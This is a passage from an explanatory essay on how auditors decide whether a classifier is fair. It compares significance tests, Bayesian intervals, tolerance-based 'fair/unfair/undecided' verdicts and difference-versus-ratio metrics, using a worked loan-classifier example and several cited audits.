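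The Bayesian test starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the four population shares behind the counts. By default, the prior treats every combination of shares as equally likely. The test then uses the data to update the prior to a posterior distribution, which under this default means adding one to each count. (The prior and posterior are Dirichlet distributions, which describe sets of shares that sum to 1, and "multinomial" refers to the model of how the counts arise.) A computer draws many sets of shares from the posterior, calculates the gap for each, and takes the middle 95% of these gaps as a "credible interval". The auditor rejects the hypothesis of zero gap if zero lies outside the interval. For the two girls, the interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488, which is a far more sensible result given how little can be learned from two people.

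The prior matters in such cases. When Ferrara and colleagues used priors based on the training data instead, the upper end of the girls' interval fell from 0.488 to between 0.000 and 0.037, depending on how much weight they gave the priors. For a group of 1,522 people, all the methods gave similar intervals.

The number 30 is a rule of thumb for when the normal approximation becomes safe. In a check on the census data, across all groups and 20 random splits, the procedure found 1,159 violations when it switched to the approximation at 1 and 1,118 when it switched at 5. From 20 upwards, the total was practically constant at 1,097. This is good evidence that the choice rarely matters to the total, although it can still decide a single case.

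### How much evidence a small group can supply

Some groups are too small for the test to detect a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many refusals a group needs before the test will flag it as disadvantaged, with alpha at 0.05. If the classifier refuses 30% of the population, a group of ten needs at least six refusals. This rises to eight if the classifier refuses 40%, and nine if it refuses 50%. If the classifier refuses 90%, even a group whose members were all refused needs at least 35 members to be flagged.

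The figure of 35 can be checked by hand. Suppose the refusal rate outside the group is known to be 0.9, and the classifier refuses all n members of the group. With the default prior, the posterior probability that the group's true refusal rate is below 0.9 is 0.9^(n + 1). A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the auditor needs this probability to be below 0.025. It is 0.02503 for n = 34, which is just too high, and 0.0225 for n = 35.

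In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, which restates the case for tests, Ferrara (2026) calls the region below these limits a "no-power zone". The limits are probably the most useful part of the method for someone planning an audit, because they show in advance which groups need more data. They also show how much the test can overlook. If the overall refusal rate is 30% and a group of ten has five refusals, the test does not flag the group, even though its refusal rate in the sample is 20 percentage points higher.

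The small-sample test also doesn't keep false alarms at exactly 5%. Suppose a group of ten has the same true refusal rate as everyone else, 30%. By chance, it will have six or more refusals about 4.7% of the time and none about 2.8% of the time. The test flags the first result as unfavourable treatment and the second as favourable, so the false alarm rate is about 7.6%. Ferrara and colleagues describe their credible intervals as calibrated for any sample size. That is true on average over the rates the prior allows, but not for every rate.

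### The loan classifier under the test

The loan classifier easily passes the significance test on selection rates, the method's main measure. The rates are 0.50 and 0.48, and the p-value is about 0.6.

The gap of 0.09 in true positive rates is much closer to the threshold for significance. It is 1.85 times its standard error of 0.049, which gives a p-value of about 0.065. At the usual alpha of 0.05, the Wald test does not reject the hypothesis that the rates are equal, so the classifier passes.

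The test in most introductory textbooks gives the opposite verdict. It reasons that if the null hypothesis is true, both groups have the same rate, so the best estimate of that rate pools them: 471 approvals among all 600 repayers, or 0.785. The standard error is then

√(0.785 × 0.215 × (1/500 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.045,

z is 2.00, and the p-value is about 0.046. Pooling makes the standard error smaller here because it replaces group B's rate of 0.71 with one further from a half, where rates vary less. Both tests are respectable, and they agree when the gap is far from the line.

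Group B had 29 refusals among its repayers, one fewer than the 30 that the procedure requires for the Wald test, so an auditor who followed the rules would use the Bayesian test. With the default prior, its interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.19. This just excludes zero, so the classifier fails. But if the computer made 10,000 random draws, the interval would include zero in roughly one run in ten, and the classifier would pass. An auditor who had set the switching point at 20, which made no difference to the total in the census data, would have used the Wald test and passed the classifier.

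All of this concerns only true positive rates, but equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The gap in false positive rates is 0.05, with a p-value of about 0.29. An auditor who tests both gaps at the 0.05 significance level has almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm when both true gaps are zero. The simplest correction is to halve the significance level to 0.025 for each gap, and then none of the three tests would give a significant result.

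Suppose the auditor had tested ten times as many people and found the same rates. The standard error would fall to about 0.015. The p-value would be below one in a hundred million under either the Wald test or the pooled test, so the classifier would fail both. Its observed gap would still be 0.09, so it would still pass a fixed cut-off of 0.10.

### Large samples and trivial gaps

That result is reasonable if a gap of 0.09 matters. But the same thing happens with trivial gaps, like the earlier one between approval rates of 50.0% and 49.7%. Two real populations seldom have exactly the same rate, so an auditor who keeps collecting data will eventually reject the null hypothesis for almost any classifier. Statisticians distinguish statistical significance, which means chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, from practical significance, which means the gap is large enough to matter. As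 Cascio and Aguinis point out, a result significant at 0.01 does not show a larger gap than one significant only at 0.05.

Defenders of the test can reply that nobody has to read the p-value alone. Ferrara and colleagues also have the auditor report the estimated gap and its interval, and a reader who sees an interval from 0.001 to 0.005 can judge that the gap is tiny. This is a good defense of the report but not of the verdict, because the last step of their algorithm checks only whether p is below alpha. It would record "Fairness violation detected" for that interval.

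An auditor could instead require a gap to be both significant and large, as Colorado's draft insurance rule did. In simulations of hiring, *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* found that adding significance tests to the four-fifths rule removed many of its false alarms. But a rule with both requirements can only reduce the number of classifiers that fail, so it will miss more real disparities than either test would alone. It also brings back the fixed cut-off that the significance test was supposed to replace. An auditor could also test against a tolerance above zero, but *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes that most existing methods test a single exact value.

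### Small samples and the burden of proof

With small samples the problem is the reverse, because the test often misses real gaps. If the loan classifier's true positive rates were really 0.80 and 0.70, a Wald test on a sample of this size would detect the gap only a little more than half the time. Someone who favours the test would say that this is a fault of the sample, and that applying a cut-off to the same people would just be guessing with more confidence. That seems right, but it is a reason to withhold a verdict when the sample is small, not to pass the classifier.

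Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that the true gap is zero or even small. The Wald interval for the loan classifier, for example, extends to 0.19. Ferrara and colleagues carefully word their other outcome as "No statistically significant violation", but it covers very different situations. A classifier that refuses 90% of people overall and all 34 members of one group gets the same result as one that treats two groups of 10,000 identically. A company that wants to advertise its product as fair has little reason to explain the difference.

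Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the choice as one between an optimist, who presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist, who presumes that it is unfair. (Their own tests check whether each group gets at least some minimum accuracy, not whether groups are equal, but the choice is the same.) Under the optimist's rule, a company that suspects its model works badly for a small group can avoid a bad verdict by not collecting more data about that group.

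They checked whether this happens in practice by training models on larger and larger portions of standard datasets. The optimist's measure of fairness tended to rise as data were added, which suggests that companies would gain from collecting more. But the extra data were used for training, and the models improved. When a lender tests a finished classifier on more people, the classifier stays the same and any unfairness is more likely to be detected. The experiment therefore does little to address the worry about audits.

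Testing many groups adds to the difficulty. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from a plausible list of European attributes. If each test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, an auditor who tested every group at the 0.05 level would expect about 130 false alarms from a perfectly fair classifier. A stricter alpha would reduce these, but it would also make disparities in small groups even harder to find.

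Some practitioners have responded by giving the test a smaller role. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes an audit of software that helps decide whether a health insurer will cover a treatment. The auditors used a significance test on error rates only as an initial screen, because it does not measure practical importance and can miss meaningful gaps in small subgroups. The four-fifths rule had much the same role in 1978.

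### What chance leaves unexplained

Even a correct rejection shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation. In his dissent in *Castaneda*, Justice Powell accepted that the shortfall of Mexican-American jurors was not an accident, but thought neutral causes were more likely than deliberate discrimination. In *Palmer v. Shultz* (1987), which Cascio and Aguinis discuss, a federal appeals court endorsed a two-sided test at 0.05 but stressed that statistics cannot show whether an unlikely disparity comes from discrimination or from a legitimate factor. It still let courts infer discrimination from a sufficiently improbable disparity unless the employer offers another explanation. A fixed cut-off has the same limitation. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, conclude that some tests of selection rates are statistically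 more robust than the four-fifths rule, but that all of them share critical limitations when used to identify disparate impact after the fact.

The need for a significance test also depends on whether the auditor wants to generalise. Cascio and Aguinis observe that no test is necessary if an employer uses a selection procedure once, on one set of applicants, and nobody wants to infer anything about other applicants. If the 1,200 people in the loan example were the lender's only applicants, group B's creditworthy members would have received nine fewer loans than at group A's approval rate, whatever the p-value. The test becomes relevant when the auditor wants to know how the classifier will treat future applicants.

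### Is the threshold "no longer arbitrary"?

Ferrara and colleagues claim that under their method the threshold for calling a classifier unfair is "no longer arbitrary", because the chosen test and alpha determine it and it adjusts to the size of the group. The adjustment is an improvement. For the loan classifier, the Wald test amounts to a cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.096. The cut-off would be about 0.03 with ten times the data and about 0.30 with a tenth of it. A fixed cut-off does not change with the uncertainty, so applying one of 0.10 to a sample of 120 people would produce verdicts that were mostly noise.

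But the auditor still chooses alpha, and 0.05 is as much a convention as four-fifths. The loan classifier would fail the Wald test at an alpha of 0.10 and pass all three tests at 0.01. The auditor also chooses whether to use the Wald test or the pooled one, where to switch to the Bayesian test, and which prior to give it. In the loan example, the first two choices change the verdict. Alpha has a clearer meaning than four-fifths, since it is roughly the rate of false alarms the auditor will accept when the true gap is zero. To justify a particular alpha, the auditor would have to weigh the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed disparities, and the test's formula includes neither harm.

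The least defensible choice is the zero in the null hypothesis. It commits the auditor to treating any true gap, however small, as a violation once there are enough data to detect it, even though zero looks neutral because it stands for perfect equality. Few people who use these tests seem to believe that every true gap is a violation. If they think a true gap of 0.002 is acceptable and one of 0.15 is not, they already have some limit in mind, but the test does not include it.

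## The view that a verdict needs a tolerance, an interval and room for "undecided"

A tolerance puts that limit into the rule. Before looking at the results, the auditor names the largest true gap that would be acceptable. The auditor then calculates a confidence interval and calls the classifier "fair" if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, "unfair" if the whole interval lies beyond it, and "undecided" if the interval crosses the limit. (How to choose the tolerance is a separate problem, which turns on the consequences of a gap.)

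Suppose the tolerance for the loan classifier is 0.10. The 90% interval for the gap in true positive rates is 0.09 plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.01 to 0.17. It includes values on both sides of the tolerance, so the verdict is "undecided". With group A's results unchanged, the verdict would have been "fair" if the classifier had approved between 78 and 83 of group B's 100 repayers instead of 71, and "unfair" if it had approved 61 or fewer. Changing one or two decisions can still move a classifier into or out of "undecided", but it can't change the verdict from "fair" to "unfair".

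The rule also gives sensible results for two earlier examples. The lender with 500,000 applicants in each group and a gap of 0.3 percentage points has an interval from about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, so it counts as fair under any tolerance an auditor is likely to choose. The German loan data have an impact ratio of 0.77 and an interval from 0.68 to 0.87, which includes the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, so they are undecided.

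### Two one-sided tests

The rule for "fair" comes from drug regulation. A company that sells a generic drug has to show that the drug acts in the body much as the original does. Failing to find a difference is not enough. In 1987 Schuirmann proposed testing whether the difference is small enough by using two one-sided tests, often abbreviated to TOST.

The auditor tests two hypotheses about the loan classifier. The first is that the true gap is 0.10 or more, and the second is that it is −0.10 or less. The auditor has to reject both to call the classifier fair. The second is easy to reject because the observed gap is 0.19 above −0.10, or nearly four standard errors. But the observed gap is only 0.01 below 0.10, or a fifth of a standard error, so the p-value for the first hypothesis is about 0.42.

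Rejecting both hypotheses at the 0.05 level means the 90% interval lies inside the tolerance. The interval covers 90% because each test uses one end of it and leaves 5% beyond that end. If the true gap is 0.10 or more, the auditor will wrongly call the classifier fair at most about 5% of the time.

The choice of starting hypothesis determines who has to produce evidence:

| What the auditor tries to show | Assumed until the data show otherwise | p-value for the loan classifier |
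|---|---|---|
| The true gap is not zero | It is zero | 0.065 |
| The true gap is above 0.10 | It is 0.10 or less | 0.58 |
| The true gap is between −0.10 and 0.10 | It is outside that range | 0.42 |

The first row is the Wald test, under which a lender passes if the auditor has too little data. The three-way rule combines the other two rows, so both "fair" and "unfair" require evidence. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) argue that the burden of proof should fall on the firm, because it controls the system. They call the middle verdict "Insufficient Information" and say that it does not count as a pass. Who bears the burden depends on this choice as well as on the arithmetic, because if a lender may keep using an undecided classifier, the burden returns to the auditor.

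### Thirty-four insurers and two tolerances

Huang and Hooker tried their method on car insurance in Illinois. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the premiums that 34 insurers quoted to one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, across 923 zip codes. Huang and Hooker compared zip codes where at least half the residents are not white with the rest, after adjusting for local insurance losses and whether the zip code is in Chicago.

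They took two tolerances from existing rules. The four-fifths rule allows a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, and a draft Colorado rule suggested a difference of at most 5% of the average premium, or $18.51 a year. An insurer had to meet both to pass, and all 34 failed. Their estimates for three of the insurers show how much depended on the stricter tolerance:

| Insurer | Extra premium in minority zip codes (90% interval) | Verdict by the price ratio | Verdict by the 5% limit |
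|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property and Casualty | 37% to 49% | Unfair | Unfair |
| State Farm | 22% to 28% | Undecided | Unfair |
| Garrison | 8% to 11% | Fair | Unfair |

Huang and Hooker write that no interval comes near the upper limit of the price ratio, but their figures for State Farm cross it. Garrison's interval is narrow, but its verdict still changes because the disagreement is about whether an extra $34 a year is acceptable, which more data would not resolve.

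The data are a limited guide to real discrimination because they describe neighbourhoods rather than individual customers, and because the insurance industry disputed the measure of risk.

The usual formula can also give an interval of the wrong width. Ordinary regression software treats the part of a price that the regression model can't explain as random noise. A pricing algorithm has no such noise, since it always quotes the same price for the same profile. When Huang and Hooker used a formula that allows for this, the standard errors for individual insurers were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the ordinary ones. An auditor using the ordinary formula would therefore have been too confident about some insurers and too cautious about others.

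### How much data a verdict takes

The auditor would need a standard error of about 0.006, instead of 0.049, to call the loan classifier fair at a tolerance of 0.10 if the rates stayed the same in a larger sample. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this would take about 65 times as much data, or 78,000 people. Recruiting more people only from group B would not be enough, because group A's 500 repayers alone contribute a standard error of 0.018. Drawing equal numbers from the two groups would cut the total to about 40,000.

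Even 78,000 people would give only an even chance of success. If the true gap is 0.09, a new sample will show a gap above 0.09 about half the time, and the interval will then cross 0.10 again. Huang and Hooker give a formula for planning an audit that has a better chance:

n ≥ n₀ × s² × (z₁ + z₂)² / (d − Δ)²,

where n₀ is the size of a pilot sample, s is the standard error in it, d is the tolerance and Δ is the true gap that the auditor expects. The number z₁ is 1.645 for tests at the 0.05 level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of reaching the verdict. For the loan classifier, n is about 177,000.

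These numbers are large because the gap of 0.09 is so close to the tolerance of 0.10. With the same rates and a tolerance of 0.05, about four times the present data would be enough to call the classifier unfair. With the present sample and a tolerance of 0.10, a classifier with a true gap of zero would have about an even chance of being found fair. An auditor can work this out from a small pilot, and it would be a mistake to start a large audit without doing so.

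*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), a study of how gaps change when a developer updates a model, describes a less obvious problem. The study uses a margin of half a percentage point and leaves a comparison "inconclusive" if the interval crosses it. If the intervals miss the true value 5% of the time, at most 5% of all audits reach a wrong conclusion. But the share of wrong conclusions among audits that reach one can be much higher, because

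P(wrong, given a conclusion) = P(wrong) / P(conclusion).

Suppose the loan classifier's true gap were 0.11, slightly beyond the tolerance. Only about one in ten samples of the present size would yield a verdict, and more than a third of those verdicts would be "fair". A regulator who saw only the audits with a verdict would be misled, so the undecided ones need to be published too.

### Many groups at once

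Each extra group an auditor tests adds to the expected number of false alarms, as the example of 2,592 groups showed. A tolerance helps somewhat, because the false-alarm rate reaches 5% only when a group's true gap equals the tolerance, and is lower when the gap is well within it.

An auditor who gives one verdict for the whole classifier, and says "fair" only when every group passes, doesn't need to correct for the number of groups to guard against a false "fair" verdict. Such a mistake would require passing a group whose true gap is beyond the tolerance, and that happens at most about 5% of the time however many other groups there are. If the auditor instead publishes a list of groups for which the classifier is fair, each entry adds to the chance of a false "fair" verdict.

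In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish "certifying", which means guaranteeing something about how the classifier performs for particular groups, from "flagging", which means picking out groups that seem to be badly served. They think a false certificate does more harm than a false flag, so they hold certificates to a stricter standard. The chance that even one certificate is wrong should be at most 5%, or another level the auditor chooses.

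They do this with the bootstrap, roughly as follows:

1. Measure every group's gap in the test records. (They usually compare a group with the average for everyone, but another reference group works too.)
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from those records, with replacement, and measure every gap again.
3. Find the largest change in any group's gap, after scaling the changes so that tiny groups don't dominate.
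4. Repeat the second and third steps several hundred times, and find the value that 95% of these largest changes stay below.
5. Use that value to set a margin of error for every group, with wider margins for smaller groups.

Since the margin is wide enough for the worst group in 95% of the redraws, all the bounds should hold at once about 95% of the time. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of groups. It is more cautious than necessary when groups overlap, as "women" and "women under 25" do. The bootstrap accounts for the overlap because it uses the same redrawn sample for every group.

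Cherian and Candès first describe a version of the scaling in the third step that gives useless bounds for all but the largest groups. Their improved version gives margins of roughly the ordinary width to any group above a chosen share of the sample, which was 1% in their experiments. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples. In one simulation, bounds that should all hold at once 90% of the time did so 81% to 85% of the time with up to 400 records, and about 88% with 800 or 1,600.

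For flagging, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group against the tolerance and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 48 groups and a limit of 10%, the auditor compares the smallest with a threshold of 0.10/48, the second with 2 × 0.10/48, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold, and flags that group and all those before it.

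Cherian and Candès applied both methods to COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict which defendants will reoffend. Using data on 6,781 defendants and a tolerance of five percentage points, they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 as having a false positive rate too far above average. This finding was useful because earlier work had concentrated on race. They also certified that, among defendants whom COMPAS labelled high-risk, African-Americans were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than Caucasians. The developer of COMPAS had used this second measure to defend it. The same classifier can therefore receive a certificate on one measure and a flag on another.

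For equalized odds, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the permitted error probability between the two gaps. If the auditor of the loan classifier permits 10% in total, each gap gets a 95% interval. The interval extends to 0.19 for true positive rates and to 0.14 for false positive rates, so the auditor could certify that the equalized-odds difference is at most 0.19.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* uses "certify" in the opposite sense, for showing that a gap exceeds the tolerance. The certificate is a lower bound on the true gap. For the loan classifier, the 95% lower bound is about 0.01, which is evidence of some gap but not of one above 0.10. The paper also offers a second set of tests for early warning, which miss fewer real violations but raise more false alarms near the tolerance. This trade-off seems sensible for a company checking its own model before release, when a false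 alarm leads to little more than a second check.

### Empirical likelihood

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bootstrap with a method that doesn't need repeated sampling. It gives each test record a weight, and the weights sum to one. If the weights are equal, the weighted gap is the observed gap. To test another value for the gap, such as the tolerance, the method finds the most nearly equal weights that make the weighted gap match it. The more unequal those weights have to be, the less compatible the data are with that value.

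To measure how unequal the weights are, the auditor divides their product by what it would be if they were equal, takes the logarithm and multiplies by −2. In large samples the result follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the auditor a p-value. When testing whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, the auditor sets the measure to zero if the observed gap does not. The loan classifier's gap of 0.09 is within the tolerance of 0.10, so the method would not flag it. Across several groups, Tang and colleagues also use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

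They compared empirical likelihood with the bootstrap on simulated data with two to ten groups and 2,000 to 8,000 records. Each method produced regions meant to contain the true gaps 95% of the time. The empirical likelihood regions did so 93.7% to 95.5% of the time, and the bootstrap regions 89.4% to 93.3%. With 4,000 records and ten groups, the bootstrap took 50 minutes, empirical likelihood 28 minutes, and a simplified version of empirical likelihood about two seconds. With only 400 records and ten groups, the full empirical likelihood method was slower than the bootstrap.

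The gain in accuracy is worth having, but the comparison is less favourable than it looks. Tang and colleagues used Cherian and Candès's first version of the bootstrap, not the improved one, and they simulated prediction errors from a regression rather than approvals and refusals. The times also appear to cover all 2,000 repetitions of the experiment, so a single bootstrap audit would probably take under two seconds, and few auditors would change methods to save so little time.

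A more serious problem is that Tang and colleagues use the tolerance only for flagging. For certification, they test whether the gap is zero and issue "a certificate of fairness" if the data do not rule that out. An auditor could therefore obtain a certificate for almost any classifier by testing it on few enough people. The three-way rule would give many of these classifiers a verdict of "undecided".

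Their method also assumes that the auditor knows the reference value exactly. If group A's true positive rate is taken to be exactly 0.80, testing the loan classifier for a gap of zero gives a p-value of 0.03, so it would fail certification. Allowing for the uncertainty in group A's rate raises the p-value to 0.052, and the classifier would pass. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, which three of the same four authors wrote later, adds a condition that the error in the reference value must be negligible, but an auditor who compares two groups in one modest sample will often fail to meet it.

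### Probabilities instead of intervals

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, use a Bayesian method. It requires a prior, but it produces actual probabilities, which many readers mistakenly think any 95% interval provides. They start from each group's confusion matrix, the table of four counts of the positives and negatives the classifier got right and wrong. They then use a flat prior and random draws, as in the small-sample test of Ferrara and colleagues. Because each draw covers the whole table, the auditor can calculate any combination of measures from it, such as accuracy and equalized odds together.

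For the loan classifier, this gives a probability of about 0.43 that the true gap in true positive rates is above 0.10. The probability is higher for the equalized-odds difference, about 0.52, because the gap in false positive rates might exceed the limit instead. An auditor who wanted 95% certainty either way would still be undecided, but the lender learns more from hearing that the chance is about even than from hearing only that the auditor is undecided.

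(These figures describe the true gap. Barrainkua and colleagues add a step in which the computer also draws a new confusion matrix from each set of shares. That gives the spread of gaps in a repeat test of the same size, which is wider.)

They mostly use the method to compare two algorithms. They define a "region of practical equivalence", within which differences are too small to matter, and calculate the probability that one algorithm is better than the other by a margin outside that region. In one comparison on German credit data, the first algorithm had an accuracy of 0.69 and a gap in true positive rates of 0.05, while the second had an accuracy of 0.61 and a gap of 0.15. Although the first looks clearly better on both measures, the probability that it really was better on both was only 0.23, and the probability that the second was better on both was 0.22.

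That result came from ten-fold cross-validation, in which developers train an algorithm ten times and test it each time on a different tenth of the data. The ten training sets overlap, so the results are not independent. Barrainkua and colleagues add up the ten confusion matrices and divide the total by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the results. If ρ is 0.1, then 1,000 test records count as about 526.

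Their method has no built-in correction for testing many groups, and their experiments compare two groups at a time. An auditor could use the same draws to calculate the probability that every group is within the tolerance. But with a flat prior and dozens of small groups, that probability would nearly always be low, even for a fair classifier.

### What an audit should report

A bare verdict of "fair" is hard to check under any of these methods, since it depends on a tolerance, an interval and a choice of groups. Taken together, the proposals require an auditor to publish at least:

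- the counts for each group, which for equalized odds means four numbers per group, so that readers can redo the calculation with another measure or tolerance
- the interval, with its confidence level and the formula behind it
- the tolerance and the reason for it
- every measure and group that the auditor tried, including those that showed nothing

Huang and Hooker recommend that the auditor make all the choices before seeing any data. They also want the auditor to record the model's version and the time of each query, so that a later auditor can tell whether the firm has changed the model. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* repeats its analysis with three other margins, from 0.1 to 1 percentage point. This takes little effort and shows readers whether the conclusion depends on the margin.

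The company Anterior's audit of its own software for health insurers comes fairly close to this standard. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* covers 7,166 cases that nurses had also reviewed, and counts any disagreement with the nurse as an error. It uses a tolerance of five percentage points and 95% intervals, which are stricter than the 90% intervals used in the two one-sided tests. In the main analysis, all the intervals for sex, age and a rough measure of income were within the tolerance.

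For race, the simple comparison gave an interval from −4.8 to 3.7 points, also within the five-point tolerance. But the records gave the patient's race in only 920 cases, and when Anterior adjusted for the type of treatment and other factors, the intervals extended slightly beyond the tolerance. The company called the result inconclusive, which counts in its favour because it could have reported the simple comparison as a pass.

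Anterior justifies the tolerance less well. It describes five points as the smallest difference that would matter in this kind of work, without showing why. The software's error rate was about 6%, so a gap of five points would mean that one group's error rate was nearly twice another's, which might well matter to a patient in that group. This is also a single company's audit of its own product, so it is weak evidence of how other companies report theirs.

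### Delay, small groups and bad data

A lender might prefer an "undecided" verdict, because it could keep using the classifier, promise to gather more data, and never gather enough. Huang and Hooker answer that an insufficient result should lead to more data collection or another step the auditor specified in advance. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) likewise includes "collect more data" as one of four possible recommendations.

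Neither proposal works without a deadline and a consequence, such as suspending the classifier if the verdict is still undecided after a year. The auditor also has to plan the extra data collection. If the lender adds applicants a few at a time and stops as soon as the interval falls inside the tolerance, it will get a false "fair" more than 5% of the time.

I think "undecided" is worth keeping as a verdict, though the worry about delay is a reason to be careful about what follows it. A fixed cut-off would give the lender an answer today, but on the present data that answer would depend heavily on chance.

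Small groups are a harder problem. Suppose the classifier approves 80% of repayers in a small group, the same share as in a much larger group. The 90% interval for the gap fits inside a tolerance of 0.10 only if the small group has at least about 44 repayers, and inside 0.05 only if it has about 174. With fewer, even exact equality in the sample isn't enough for a verdict of "fair". A very large gap may still be detectable in a small group, but Ferrara and colleagues show with their "no-power zone" that even this can be impossible when a classifier refuses nearly everyone.

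To get larger samples, an auditor can sometimes combine several years of data or recruit more people from small groups. Merging groups also gives larger numbers, but it can hide the disparity the auditor was looking for. Anterior compared white patients with everyone else, so opposite gaps for Black and Asian patients could cancel out. Some groups will never have enough people, and an honest auditor will have to say so and look for other kinds of evidence. That may not satisfy the people in those groups, but a "fair" verdict based on a dozen cases would not protect them either.

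Finally, the interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. Suppose that 10 of the 100 people in group B whom the auditor counted as repayers would not have repaid, and that the classifier approved them at the same 25% rate as other non-repayers. The true positive rate among the real repayers would then be about 0.76 instead of 0.71, and the gap would be 0.04 instead of 0.09. This error is as large as the standard error, but more data would not shrink it. With 65 times as many people and the same share of wrong labels, the auditor would get a very narrow interval centred on the wrong gap.

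Missing information about groups causes similar problems. Anterior's records gave the race of 13% of its patients, who may differ from the rest. Huang and Hooker had to infer race from neighbourhood, and they warn that such substitutes can bias the estimated gap. The nurses in Anterior's audit may also have been wrong, and if they made the same mistakes as the software about one group of patients, the audit would not have detected them.

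These errors affect a fixed cut-off and a significance test just as much, but readers may think an interval covers all the uncertainty. An auditor can reduce that risk by having a sample of the labels checked and by recalculating the interval under a few plausible assumptions about the errors. If different assumptions lead to different verdicts, the overall verdict should be "undecided", however narrow the intervals are.

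## The view that no single number should decide

An auditor can apply a cut-off, a significance test or a tolerance only after deciding what to measure, for which groups and on which data. People who think no single number should decide argue that these earlier choices often settle the verdict. The loan classifier is a good example:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Difference | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
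|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals among all applicants | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Refusals among those who would repay | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Approvals among those who would not repay | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Repayers among approved applicants | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

With a four-fifths cut-off, the classifier passes if the ratio compares approvals of creditworthy applicants (0.89) but fails if it compares refusals of creditworthy applicants (0.69), although both ratios describe the same decisions about the same people. For approvals of people who would not repay, the ratio is exactly 0.80, which passes under the 1978 guidelines but fails under the definition by Feldman and colleagues.

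Fairness measures can disagree no matter how many people an auditor tests. Suppose 50% of group A would repay a loan but only 30% of group B would, and a classifier approves exactly 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both populations. The true equalized-odds difference is zero, so the classifier is perfectly fair by that measure. But it approves 50% of group A and 38% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.76. Among approved applicants, 80% in group A would repay and 63% in group B, a ratio of 0.79. Both ratios fall below the four-fifths cut-off of 0.8.

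### Differences and ratios

Once the auditor has chosen a rate, there is still a choice between subtracting and dividing. If the lower rate is 0.8 times the higher rate, then

higher − lower = higher − 0.8 × higher = 0.2 × higher.

The four-fifths rule allows a difference of 0.16 between two groups' rates when the higher rate is 0.80, but only 0.004 when it is 0.02. It matches a cut-off of 0.1 for the difference only when the higher rate is 0.50. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer fails the four-fifths rule and the second passes, but a cut-off of 0.1 for the difference would reverse both verdicts. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the first employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity, since its procedure affects far fewer Black applicants.

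Watkins and Chen (2024) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that a ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. The lender approves 80% of group A's creditworthy applicants. To pass a four-fifths cut-off on approvals, it must approve at least 64% of group B's, which allows a gap of 0.16. To pass on refusals, it can refuse at most 25% of group B's, which allows a gap of only 0.05. The observed gap is 0.09, so the lender passes on approvals and fails on refusals. An advantage of using the difference instead of the ratio is that it is 0.09 either way.

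Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, nevertheless prefer ratios. They subtract the ratio from 1, so that zero means equality, and show that

1 − ratio = difference / higher rate.

Since no rate exceeds 1, the left-hand side is never smaller than the difference. A classifier with a ratio of at least 0.9 therefore has a difference of at most 0.1. The reverse doesn't hold, because a difference of 0.1 can go with any ratio from 0 to 0.9. In their example, a model wrongly labels 2% of Black people and 1% of white people as likely to reoffend. The difference is only 0.01, but Black people are twice as likely to get the wrong label. (The usual pair of cut-offs, 0.8 and 0.1, doesn't have this one-way relationship, which is why the employer that hires 90% and 73% can pass on the ratio and fail on the difference.)

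Yeh and colleagues tested how far the difference and the ratio between groups diverge on real data by drawing 1.5 million random logistic regression models (simple classifiers that add up weighted inputs) for each of several settings. They used the COMPAS data on defendants and a collection of political statements labelled as true or false, with Democratic and Republican speakers as the groups. The models' accuracy stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, and its difference and ratio changed nearly together. False positive rates and miss rates (the share of actual positives that a model misses) ranged from 0 to 1, and the same difference in these rates could correspond to very different ratios. Removing the group and its close proxies from the inputs kept the differences small, but the ratios still ranged from 0 to 1. A developer might therefore meet a cut-off for the difference without doing anything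 to make the model fairer.

Nobody would use most random models, so this experiment is better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens. Yeh and colleagues also trained models to balance accuracy against fairness. With one training method, it hardly mattered whether they penalised the difference or the ratio. With another, models that met a limit on the difference in miss rates for COMPAS defendants had widely varying ratios.

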